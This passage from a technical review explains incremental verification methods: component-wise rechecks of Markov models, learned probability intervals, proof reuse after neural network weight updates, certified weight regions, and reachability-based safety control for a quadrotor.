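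Their own method recognises common arrangements of services, such as "try each in turn", and looks up a formula that an expert has already derived for each one. It leaves the results as a set of linked formulas instead of multiplying them out. Calculating the same chance of success then took 287 operations, and the graph took 2.6 seconds. The method saves this work only in fields where somebody has built a library of arrangements.

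A stored formula only describes a system in which the action in each state is already chosen. A model with ten states and two possible actions in each has 1,024 fixed policies, and each may need its own formula. *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2012) points out that the stored-formula approach can therefore grow exponentially on Markov decision processes, and that it also cannot handle changes in a model's structure.

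The other limitation is that the verifier may have to search a whole interval to find the worst case. In the mission example, a higher p always means more risk, so substituting the upper end of the interval gives the worst case. In a larger model, raising one probability may increase the risk in some circumstances and reduce it in others, so the worst case may lie at the lower end or somewhere in between.

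### Recomputing only the affected components

A verifier can keep the numbers from its last run, rather than a formula, and recompute only those that a revision could have changed. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu do this in *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (2011) by splitting the model into *strongly connected components*, which are groups of states, each as large as possible, in which the system can get from any state to any other.

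The chance of failure from a state depends only on what can happen afterwards. Suppose a survey drone takes off, flies to a site, photographs it and returns. It may repeat attempts within a stage but never goes back to an earlier stage, so each stage is a component. If new data change the probabilities for photography, the verifier has to recompute the chance of failure for that stage and the two before it, but not for the return flight. If the data change only the probabilities for take-off, the verifier recomputes only that stage.

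The algorithm works through the components from the end of the model to the beginning. It skips a component if none of its own probabilities have changed and the figures for the states that follow it are the same as before. It can also skip the component if those figures have changed by less than a small tolerance, because the component's own figures then change by less than that tolerance too. These small errors could add up over many revisions, so designers should compare each new figure with the last fully computed one.

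Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu tested the method on models of network protocols. In each test they changed the probabilities in three randomly chosen states and measured how long it took to find the new highest probability of a given event over all the choices the model leaves open. The times below are in seconds. The last two columns leave out the time to find the components, which the verifier finds only once.

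| Model | States | Ordinary method | By component, from scratch | By component, after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing network addresses | 1,735,014 | 1,143 | 126 | 12.4 |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 144 | 16.4 | 0.9 |
| Reaching agreement, 3 processes | 729,337 | 74.1 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Reaching agreement, 2 processes | 32,486 | 237 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

Reusing old results made the recheck about 50 times faster in the best case. In the last row it saved nothing, although that model is the smallest of the four. The saving depends on where the change falls and how the model divides into components. If a robot can always return to any place it has visited, its model may have a single large component, and then every change requires a full recomputation.

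The policy also affects how the model divides into components, because it rules out some transitions. *Finding the Best Partitioning Policy for Efficient Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Dastranj, Alidoost Nia and Kargahi, 2021) models a solar-powered sensor network under different policies. In one situation, the model had 2,224 components under one policy and 5,004 under another. The paper compares the number and size of the components but does not measure how long the rechecks took.

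A more serious limit is that the method of Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu requires the revision to leave the set of transitions unchanged. A probability may move from 1% to 2%, but not from zero to 1%. The method therefore cannot handle a revision that adds a new way to fail, which is the kind most likely to invalidate a safety certificate.

Forejt and colleagues allow some changes in structure. In one example, a device sends K test messages before claiming a network address. If K rises from 4 to 5, the device's behavior changes only after four messages, when it sends a fifth instead of claiming the address. The verifier re-examines the states where the change affects what the device does next and adds any new states that follow. It then starts its search for the worst case from the choices that were worst in the old model. For one series of models, reusing earlier work in this way cut the build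 time from 4,376 seconds to 358. Solving them was at best about twice as fast, and in a few cases slightly slower. The changed number must already appear in the model's description, so this method does not cover unforeseen kinds of failure either.

Engineers who want a certificate also have to check how the solver decides when to stop. A common method, *value iteration*, starts with an estimated failure probability of zero for most states and raises the estimates on each pass until they barely change. Suppose that on each step a system has a 0.01% chance of failing, a 0.01% chance of finishing safely, and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run it fails half the time, but the first pass raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0001. A solver that stops when no estimate changes by more than 0.001 will stop there and report a risk 5,000 times too low. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu note that linear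 programming gives an exact answer, apart from rounding errors, but usually only for fairly small models. A certificate based on value iteration needs a separate proof that the reported risk is not too low.

### Learning the ranges from data

Faster rechecks help only if the probability ranges in the model are right. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) learn these ranges while the system runs in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. Their method starts with a very wide range for every uncertain transition and computes the policy with the best worst-case result. If that result does not meet the requirement, the system collects more data, updates the ranges and computes a new policy. Designers can stop at any time and use the latest policy and its worst-case figure. They have to know in advance which transitions are possible, because the method learns only how likely each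 one is.

The researchers offer two ways to update the ranges, and only one comes with a statistical guarantee. That method uses *probably approximately correct* intervals, which add a margin on both sides of each estimated probability. If the designers choose an error rate of 1%, the true model lies within all the ranges with probability at least 99%, provided that the observations are independent and the true probabilities never change. A system that rechecks after every batch also has to divide the error rate among the rechecks, as adaptive shields do with their error budget.

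This guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose steps in the ten-step mission have failed 0.8% of the time, and the designers want to show that the true rate is at most 1%. Suilen and colleagues use a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With a single unknown probability and an error rate of 1%, this margin shrinks to the required 0.2 percentage points only after about 662,000 steps. An exact calculation for rare events would need roughly 13,000. After 1,000 steps, the Hoeffding margin is about 5 percentage points, so the certificate would not hold even if no step had failed.

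*Linearly updating* intervals need far less data. Each limit of the range moves towards the observed frequency by the formula

> new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N)

where N is the number of new observations, k is the number of them in which the event occurred, and n is the weight of the old range, expressed as a number of observations. The system keeps a smaller and a larger value of n. It uses the larger one when the new data agree with the old range and the smaller one when they contradict it, so that the range moves faster after a surprise. It then adds N to both values.

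For example, suppose the failure rate per step has a range of 0.4% to 1%, and n is 500 or 1,000. If 8 of the next 1,000 steps fail, the observed rate of 0.8% is within the range, which narrows to 0.6% to 0.9%. The mission's bound falls from 0.096 to 0.086. If 20 steps fail instead, the observed rate of 2% is above the range, which moves to about 1.47% to 1.67%. The bound rises to 0.155, so the certificate fails. An adaptive shield would have ignored these data, because it accepts only tighter limits.

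But the new range does not include 2%, the steps' recent failure rate. If 2% is the true rate, the real chance of mission failure is 0.183, and a certificate with a limit of 0.16 would pass when it should fail. With further batches at the same rate, the range would approach 2% from below without reaching it.

More data can even make a linearly updating interval less likely to contain the true value. In their experiments, Suilen and colleagues start each range at 0.01% to 99.99% and set n to 5 or 10. After one batch of 10,000 observations that agree with this range, the updated range is 0.1 percentage points wide. If the true probability is 50%, the observed frequency typically differs from it by about half a percentage point, so the updated range contains the true value only about 7% of the time. They prove that the ranges stay valid as probabilities, and cite a result that the ranges converge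 to the true values in the long run if the environment does not change. Neither result guarantees that the worst-case figure at a given moment is a sound bound.

The linearly updating version was the first to find the best policy in every test environment. Its predictions were generally cautious, while a method that used single estimates instead of ranges often predicted better results than its policies achieved.

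### When the probabilities themselves change

Suilen and colleagues also tested what happens when the environment changes. An agent had to move along a chain of 30 states. One action moved it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start, while another had these probabilities reversed. They swapped the two actions after between 100 and 100,000 runs, so the best choice became the worst.

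The method caps n to help the system adapt. Suppose the system has observed a failure rate of 0.8% over 100,000 steps, and the rate then rises to 2%. Without a cap, the old data outweigh the new, and the next 1,000 steps raise the upper limit on the failure rate only to about 0.81%. With the smaller value of n capped at 500, the same 1,000 steps raise it to 1.6%.

The capped version was the only method in the comparison that found the best policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with a lower cap. It also had to try other actions sometimes, because an agent that always takes the action it rates highest may never learn that another has improved. The published comparison shows how well the policies performed after the swap, but not whether the worst-case bounds were correct.

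The researchers left the probably approximately correct (PAC) intervals out of this test because their guarantee has no meaning once the probabilities change. A designer could combine the two kinds of interval by basing the certificate on the PAC intervals and using a contradiction in the linearly updating intervals as an alarm. After an alarm, the system would treat the certificate as stale, discard the old data, and estimate the PAC intervals again from new data. Until it had collected enough, it would need a fallback that did not depend on the PAC intervals.

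### Rechecks in running software

Software engineers have built similar rechecks into *self-adaptive* systems, which monitor themselves and change their own settings when conditions change. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes an underwater vehicle that measures ocean properties such as temperature. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use at most 120 joules over that distance. When a sensor slows down or fails, the vehicle's software looks for a new speed and combination of sensors that meet these requirements.

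Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 m/s with one sensor that takes 5 measurements a second, 90% of them accurate. It gets 22.5 accurate measurements per 10 metres. If the sensor slows to 4 measurements a second, the figure falls to 18, and the current settings fail the recheck. Slowing the vehicle to 1.8 m/s would raise the figure to 20, if accuracy stays the same. The software might instead switch on a second sensor, if that does not use too much energy.

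The software has two seconds to find suitable settings after a sensor's rate changes. If it finds none, because none exist or the search is too slow, the vehicle must stop and wait until its sensors recover or a human operator sends new instructions. At 2 m/s, it can travel at most 4 metres without adequate measurements.

The same paper applies this design to a currency-trading system. Each run of the trading process must succeed with probability at least 0.9 and take at most 5 seconds of service time. When the reliability or speed of a service changes, the software has two seconds to find a combination of services that meets these requirements. If it finds none, the system skips the step that places orders, so that it does not trade on wrong or outdated information.

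Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson measured how long it takes to derive formulas for a trading system with the same six components. For 20 random designs, their method took between 0.31 and 0.54 seconds per formula, which would fit within the two-second limit. Storm took between about 1 and 818 seconds on the same designs, and two other tools exceeded the 15-minute limit every time. The software needs a new formula only when the arrangement of services changes. If only a service's reliability changes, it can substitute the new value into the existing formula. However, these timings come from a test on a server, and choosing the best combination of services would take additional time.

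The two-second limit starts when the sensors report a change, which may be long after it happened. A sensor that has slowed down is easy to notice, but a rise in a service's failure rate from 1% to 2% takes much longer to detect, as with the faulty valve in the second section. The system may place many orders in the meantime.

Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, requiring the system to finish updating its safety argument before it does anything the previous argument did not cover. The underwater vehicle can meet this standard if the original argument allows for two seconds of travel with unsuitable settings. For the trading system, the original argument would have to show that orders placed during those two seconds are acceptable. Otherwise, the system would have to stop placing orders as soon as it detected a change.

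Stopping also protects only against the harms the designers considered. A stationary underwater vehicle may drift in a current, and a trader whose orders are on hold may be unable to sell a currency that is losing value.

Another way to meet a deadline is to replace the exact calculation with simulation. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) does this for a network of sensors that monitors university buildings in Leuven, because an exact check of every setting would take too much computing power. The software simulates each setting many times and estimates, for example, how many messages the network would lose. Under Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. With that margin of error, an estimate of 9.5% would not show that the true figure is below 10%.

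Simulation also requires a probability for every choice in the model. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu consider it unsuitable for Markov decision processes in which some choices have no assigned probabilities, since a simulator has to select among the options somehow and may never select the worst ones. Weyns and Iftikhar avoid this problem by using models in which every choice has a probability, but their results depend on those probabilities being right. They limit their method to environments that change much more slowly than the software can adapt, and they exclude real-time systems.

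The component method could provide exact rechecks in such software. However, Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues say in a later overview, *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, that nobody had yet applied it in the framework for adaptive software that they describe. The speed-ups in the table above therefore come from benchmark models, not from running systems that need results by a deadline.

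## Reusing proofs about neural networks after their weights change

The rechecks in the previous section save time by skipping the parts of a model that a revision does not affect. A neural network rarely has such parts, because one round of training can slightly change every weight, and almost any weight can affect the output. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with ordinary software, where an edit usually touches a small part of a large program. The difficulty is the same whether the network is the policy or the world model. Researchers have tried reusing the old proof after an update, and proving in advance that a whole range of weights is acceptable.

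### Proving a claim one case at a time

Most of the networks in this research use *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. Consider a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

> output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. A verifier can compute a range for each neuron and add the ranges. Each neuron outputs between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the limit holds, because it doesn't account for the two neurons never both being positive.

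*Branch-and-bound* verification solves this by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Both cases pass, so the claim holds for every x. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting undecided cases on other neurons until every case passes or it finds an input that violates the claim.

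The splits form a tree, with the original problem at the root and the final cases at the ends of the branches. Once the verifier has split on every neuron, each case is a linear problem that it can solve exactly, so it always reaches an answer eventually. But a network with 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers therefore use a rule of thumb to choose splits that are likely to lead to an answer early.

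### Starting from the old tree

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, keeps the tree from the old proof. After an update, it starts with the tree's final cases instead of the whole problem. Suppose training changes both weights of the tiny network, giving ReLU(1.1x) + ReLU(−0.9x). The old split still works and gives bounds of 1.1 and 0.9. The verifier makes two checks instead of three because it skips the check of the whole range, which would have failed again.

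A tree with n final cases has n − 1 splits, so a proof from scratch takes 2n − 1 checks. If the updated network needs the same tree, starting from the final cases takes n checks. This step alone therefore saves at most about half the checks.

IVAN saves more work by also making the tree smaller. It removes any split in the old proof that improved the bound by less than a threshold in at least one of the two resulting cases. Those two cases become one, which IVAN divides using the later splits from only one of the old branches. IVAN also ranks neurons by how much splitting on them helped on average, and uses this ranking if it has to split further. In the paper's worked example, a proof from scratch takes nine checks, one starting from the old final cases takes five, and one starting from the smaller tree takes three.

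The old tree cannot make a false claim pass, because it only supplies a list of cases and the verifier checks each one with the new weights. The cases cover every input because each split separates the inputs that make a neuron's total negative from those that do not, and they still cover every input after splits are removed. Suppose retraining changes the second weight from −1 to 0.8, so the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.8x). For x of at least 0, the bound is now 1.8, and the verifier finds that x = 1 violates the claim. A poor tree can only slow the verification down. The claim also stays fixed, whereas AI tools that repair proof scripts sometimes alter it. But the tree refers to particular neurons, so it cannot be reused if the update changes the network's architecture, for example by adding a layer.

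Some updates need no new checks at all. Ugare and colleagues prove this for small changes to the last layer. Let m be the margin by which the claim held in the old proof, c the length of the vector that expresses the claim, and η the greatest possible length of the vector of values entering the last layer. If δ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, the claim still holds when

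> δ ≤ m / (c·η)

For a claim that one output exceeds another, c is √2. With a margin of 0.3 and an η of 10, δ can be up to about 0.021. Engineers have to measure δ from the network in the original proof, not from the latest update.

### How much time IVAN saves

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR10). The claims to be proved were that changing every pixel of an image by a small amount would not change its label. The researchers updated the networks by rounding the weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, a common way to make a network run faster. The geometric mean of the speedups was 2.4. In the best case, the proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5, a 43-fold speedup. For that proof, IVAN had reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28, and only the 14 final nodes needed checking.

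IVAN did even better on the ACAS-XU networks, which are for aircraft collision avoidance and have 300 neurons each. Its geometric mean speedup was 3.8x. With 16-bit rounding, it cut the total time for properties that needed more than a few splits from 305 seconds to 32. Easy properties sometimes took slightly longer with IVAN, but they took little time anyway.

The researchers also changed every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than proving from scratch, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower. The rounding columns compare total times, and the others give average speedups over 100 properties.

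| Network | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random, 2% | Random, 5% | Random, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
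| Photographs, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

With 10% changes, reuse slowed the verifier on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. The researchers say even the 2% changes altered the networks more than rounding or fine-tuning normally does. The experiments did not include further training on new data, the kind of update a learned world model would receive. How far such training moves the weights depends on the data and the length of training.

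If an update is only meant to improve performance, the old network can stay in control under its old certificate until the recheck is finished. If the new data contradict the world model behind that certificate, the system needs a fallback controller instead.

### When reuse costs more than it saves

Some verifiers calculate ranges layer by layer without splitting, and give no answer if the final ranges are too loose. To speed these up, researchers store *proof templates*. A template is a set of ranges at a middle layer that the verifier has already shown to lead to an acceptable output. If the ranges for a new query fit inside the template, the inclusion rule applies and the verifier can stop at that layer.

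Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested how often proof sharing helps. They ran 750,000 queries on each network, and the networks had 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. The queries covered different changes to an image while the network stayed the same, so the results do not directly measure reuse after a weight update. The existing strategy made verification 1.01 to 1.91 times as fast where templates were useful, and up to 14% slower where they were not.

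The difference comes from how many queries fit inside a template. Suppose a network has seven layers, a template sits after the second, and 60% of queries fit. The verifier then skips five-sevenths of the work for those queries, or about 43% of the total. It also has to build the template and compare every query with it. If no queries fit, this extra work only adds time. In the tests, 87% of queries fit for the digit network with the 1.91 speedup. For another digit network, trained differently, 0.5% fit and verification ran about 10% slower.

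A low match rate can be hard to fix. When a neuron's total could be either positive or negative, the verifier has to allow for both, which loosens the bound. This happened to both neurons in the tiny network before the split. If a neuron's sign is undecided in any query a template covers, it must also be undecided in the template. A template that covers many queries with different undecided neurons therefore becomes too loose to prove the claim.

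Das and colleagues therefore built FastCert, a tool that first tries templates on 200 sample queries per image and switches them off if too few match. Where templates didn't help, this cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%. After a weight update, engineers could run a similar trial by rechecking a few properties with and without the old tree, then use the faster method for the rest.

Another method stores *conflicts*, which are combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out. For example, if the verifier has shown that no input violates the claim while neurons 1 and 2 are both on, later queries can skip that combination. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) report speedups of up to 1.9 times on tasks such as finding how far an input can change before the network's answer changes.

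Their proof that this is safe requires the new query to be about the same network and at least as narrow as the old one, both in the inputs it considers and in the outputs it counts as violations. It does not cover weight updates, which can make an old conflict false. In the tiny network, no violation occurs while both neurons are on with the original weights, but if the second weight changes to 0.8, every violation occurs while both are on. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip the inputs that turn both neurons on and pass a false claim. IVAN avoids this because it reuses the choice of cases but not the results. To reuse conflicts after an update, a verifier would have to prove each one again for the new weights.

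### Choosing the allowed weights in advance

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do the proof before training, rather than after it. They certify that every network in a region of weights around the current ones meets the requirement. If training produces weights outside the region, the system moves them inside it. The updated network then needs no recheck, whatever data or training method produced the update. The region is a model family as defined in the first section, except that its members are networks.

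The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper bound. The tiny network is ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), where w₁ is originally 1 and w₂ is −1. On each side of zero, the output is proportional to the size of x, so checking x = 1 and x = −1 is enough. If the box allows w₁ from −0.3 to 1.2 and w₂ from −1.2 to 0.3, the output at either input is at most 1.2 + 0.3, which is exactly the limit of 1.5. If training would set the weights to 1.1 and 0.8, the system reduces the second to 0.3, and the larger of the two outputs is then 1.4.

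For a real network, the researchers search for a large box of weights by repeatedly adjusting its limits, with a penalty if the requirement might fail somewhere inside. For each example in a dataset, they calculate the range of outputs that the weights in the box could produce. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. In their experiments, the requirement is a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task. After several tasks, the weights have to stay where all the tasks' boxes overlap.

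A dataset is only a sample, so the guarantee needs a statistical margin. With N examples and a chance β of error, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality is

> √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 examples and a β of 5%, the margin subtracted from the sample accuracy is 1.2 percentage points, so if the worst accuracy in the box is 95% on the sample, the guaranteed accuracy is about 93.8%. The examples must come from the same distribution as later inputs and must not have been used to choose the box.

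In one experiment, a small convolutional network learned the ten digits one pair at a time. The method generally preserved earlier accuracy about as well as methods without a guarantee, but in the two harder versions of the test, average accuracy fell for every method as the number of pairs grew. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to detect hate speech and then updated it on other datasets. The guaranteed accuracy on the original dataset was often substantial, though the limits sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new one. The classifier was a single layer that took its inputs from a fixed large language model, so the certificate did not cover changes to the language model.

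On two digit tasks, training with the box took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The box's limits on learning can be a bigger problem than the extra time. In one set of digit tests, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task when it had to stay inside a standard box. When the researchers used some data from the second task to decide which weights most needed room to change, accuracy rose to 73%, with large differences between runs. Without those data, the best average was 39%. In deep networks, the calculated ranges also get looser with each layer, so the box may leave the early layers almost no room to change.

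A box can also prevent a necessary correction to a world model. Suppose new tests show that a train's brakes are weaker than the model predicts. If engineers certified the box to preserve the old predictions, the training system may be unable to correct them. Engineers would have to limit the requirement to predictions the new data still support and compute a new box.

### From a property of the network to a safe system

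Average accuracy is a weak safety requirement, because a network with 93.8% accuracy could make all its mistakes on the most dangerous inputs. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the box method to a requirement closer to safety. Its agents move through simple grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where they have to avoid holes in the ice. Engineers first label every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. In any state where an unsafe action is available, every policy in the certified box then chooses an action labelled safe. An agent following one of these policies therefore stays safe if it starts in a safe state and the labels are right.

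This guarantee applies to the original task, but the method is meant for adapting the policy to a new task in which actions may have different effects. If a new hole opens beside the agent's path, a step labelled safe may now lead into it, and the certificate still allows that step. The labels act as a small world model, so a revision that changes them makes the certificate out of date even if the weights stay the same.

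The proofs that IVAN reuses have the same limitation. A proof might show that a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is close, but not that the turn avoids a collision, which depends on how both aircraft move and how quickly the pilot reacts. If the network is the world model, a proof can establish what it predicts, but designers need a separate bound on the model's error to know whether those predictions are accurate.

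A proof about the whole system also has to cover many steps. If a world model has 4,500 neurons and the proof covers 50 steps of its predictions, the verifier has to handle 225,000 neurons, plus those of the policy. Designers can avoid this by proving a condition that only has to hold from one step to the next, as with neural barrier functions. Engineers can sometimes repair these functions after a change.

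Even for a single step, these methods have handled only small networks. The largest has 9,508 neurons in the IVAN tests and 8,448 in the template study. That study's fully connected networks with 4,500 neurons have roughly 2 to 4 million weights, whereas world models that generate video often have billions. Many of those models also use attention layers, which multiply calculated values together. IVAN's method of splitting on ReLU neurons does not directly apply to such layers.

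## A quadrotor that retreats when its flight model is contradicted

A proof about a network's weights can stay correct even when the surroundings stop behaving as the world model predicts. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a safety system that checks for this mismatch in flight. A learning algorithm flies a quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter, and a safety controller overrides it near the floor and ceiling. When measurements cast doubt on the flight model, the safety controller takes over earlier and steers towards states where the certificate is still credible. The quadrotor can stay there during a recheck, which takes from a fraction of a second to several hours.

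### Safety as a game against the wind

The flight model has two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. The quadrotor's acceleration is the acceleration from its thrust, minus gravity, plus a disturbance d, which stands for everything the model leaves out, such as wind. The disturbance can differ from state to state, and the designers assume a range for it at each state. The quadrotor must stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

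*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* treats the problem as a game to find the states from which this is possible. One player chooses the thrust to avoid a collision, and the other chooses the disturbance, within its range, to cause one. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the second player may respond instantly to the first. Real wind does not respond to thrust, but the guarantee has to cover every disturbance in the range, including whichever is worst for the chosen thrust.

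The score is the smallest distance to the floor or ceiling during the whole flight, and it is negative if the quadrotor goes past either. The *safety function* V(x) is the score from state x when both players play perfectly. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. To compute V, a computer lays a grid over the states and sets V at each point to l(x), the current distance to the floor or ceiling. It then repeats this update until the values stop changing:

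> new V(x) = the smaller of l(x) and V at the next state, for the best thrust against the worst disturbance

Suppose full thrust accelerates the quadrotor upwards at 5 m/s², and d is between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s². In the worst case, the quadrotor can slow its fall at only 3.5 m/s², so it needs 0.57 m to stop when falling at 2 m/s. If it is falling at that speed at an altitude of 1.5 m, V is 1.5 − 0.57 = 0.93 m. At an altitude of 0.57 m, V is zero and only immediate full thrust is safe.

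The safety controller always applies the thrust that raises V fastest, or lets it fall most slowly, against the worst disturbance. As long as the ranges are right, it has to act only at the edge of the safe set, and the learning algorithm can do anything elsewhere.

### Smaller regions that remain valid

The same calculation certifies many smaller regions. For any α of zero or more, the safety controller can keep the quadrotor among the states where V is at least α. Fisac and colleagues prove that this holds as long as the assumed disturbance range is right on the region's edge, where V equals α. The model can be wrong everywhere else, even inside the region, because the quadrotor moves continuously and cannot leave without crossing the edge, where the safety controller stops V from falling.

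Suppose a fan pushes the quadrotor down at 3 m/s² whenever it is below 0.4 m. This acceleration is outside the assumed range, and the edge of the original safe set runs through the affected air, so the original certificate fails. But every state where V equals 0.4 m has an altitude of at least 0.4 m, so the region where V is 0.4 m or more is still safe, and no new calculation is needed.

The guarantee holds only if the quadrotor is already in that region. At 1 m and falling at 2 m/s, V is 0.43 m, and the guarantee holds. At 0.8 m and the same speed, V is 0.23 m, and there is no guarantee because the edge of every certified region containing that state passes through the fan's air. Full thrust would still stop the quadrotor 0.1 m above the floor, but the old calculation doesn't establish this. From 0.6 m at the same speed, the quadrotor would crash even at full thrust. The safety controller's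 action is therefore only a best effort when no valid region can be found.

### Estimating the disturbance from data

Fisac and colleagues estimate the disturbance ranges with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function that includes an uncertainty for each estimate. The system measures the quadrotor's acceleration and subtracts the flight model's prediction. The Gaussian process uses these differences to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance d at every state. The standard deviation is small near states the quadrotor has visited and grows where data are scarce. The assumed range is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which contains the true disturbance with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

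That 95% applies to each state separately, but a certificate requires the range to be right along a whole edge. If the errors at 20 states were independent, all 20 ranges would be right only 36% of the time. Neighbouring states usually have similar disturbances, so the real figure is likely to be higher, but it can't be calculated from the 95% alone.

### Responding to surprising measurements

The safety function depends on the ranges used to compute it, so the system keeps testing those old ranges against new data:

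1. Measure the disturbance at the current state and update the Gaussian process.
2. Calculate the probability that the old ranges are still right.
3. If this probability is below a threshold, or V has reached zero, give control to the safety controller.
4. Return control to the learning algorithm once the probability recovers and V is positive.
5. Whenever possible, recompute the ranges and the safety function from all the data.

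Fisac and colleagues offer two versions of the second step. The *global* version calculates the probability that at least one region containing the current state is still valid, meaning that the old ranges are right along its whole edge. If the safety controller takes over when this probability falls to 90% and then stays in control, the quadrotor remains safe forever with probability at least 90%, again assuming that the Gaussian process describes the disturbance correctly. The calculation is hard because existing numerical methods can handle only about 25 states jointly. The researchers suggest checking about 25 points on each of several edges and using the edge with the highest probability, which is still demanding for a small robot's onboard computer.

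The *local* version checks only the current state. Suppose the old estimate of d there had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², which gives a 95% range of ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the mean to 0.6 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that d is inside the old range falls from 95% to 78%. With a threshold of 80%, the safety controller takes over, even if the quadrotor is far from the floor.

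The local check guarantees much less. With a probability of at least 78%, the safety controller can keep V from falling at that moment, but the check does not cover the next state. Its protection lasts only if a valid region happens to exist. A high threshold also causes unnecessary interventions, while a low one lets the quadrotor fly further into air that the model describes wrongly.

### Three flight experiments

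The first experiment tested the safety controller without either confidence check. A quadrotor had to learn to move between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m, starting in mid-air with every setting of its learned controller at zero. The safety function allowed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor immediately went into free fall, and the safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the ground. For a while the learned and safety controllers alternated rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which slowed learning. After about 40 seconds the quadrotor climbed away under the learned controller, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target. The safety controller then intervened only during fast descents, and the quadrotor never crashed.

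In the second experiment, the quadrotor updated its own certificate, using the local check. After 10 seconds of flight, it took about 2 seconds to compute new disturbance ranges and a new safety function. It had too little data, so the new safe set was too large. Measured disturbances soon came close to the limits of their ranges, and the safety controller repeatedly stopped the quadrotor from descending. A second update, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the safety controller stopped intervening for low confidence. A revision that seems to narrow the model can thus be wrong, and here the check limited the effects of the error until more data corrected it.

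The third experiment used a lighter quadrotor and a fan on the ground. The safety function allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², which was ample until the researchers switched on the fan after about 45 seconds. Without the local check, the quadrotor followed its target down into the moving air and hit the ground repeatedly. With the check, the safety controller took over as soon as measurements near the floor did not match the model, and the quadrotor avoided that area for the rest of the flight. The system did not recompute the safety function in either flight.

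This is good evidence that the local check can work when its guarantee is weak, though it rests on one published flight with the check and one without. The fan was also a favourable case because its effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the first mismatches appeared while the quadrotor still had enough height to retreat. A strong gust that began when the quadrotor was already near the floor would come without that early warning.

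### Why a full recheck takes so long

Staying in a smaller region keeps the quadrotor safe but can prevent it from doing its task, so the system eventually needs a new safety function. Computing one on a grid with 50 points for each state variable takes 2,500 points for the two-variable flight model. A more realistic quadrotor model has ten variables, for position, velocity, tilt and rate of tilt, and needs almost 10¹⁷ points. At a thousandth of a second per point, the calculation would take about three million years. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) say in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* that grid methods are usually limited to fewer than six variables.

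The 2026 dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* gives this limitation as the reason for learning an approximate safety function instead. Neural networks can handle more variables, but Tonkens and colleagues point out that the approximation loses the formal guarantee.

### Starting from the old safety function

Another way to save time is to start the update from the old safety function instead of from l(x). *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that the final result is conservative, meaning that it never overstates how safe a state is. The result can also be exact, depending on the revision.

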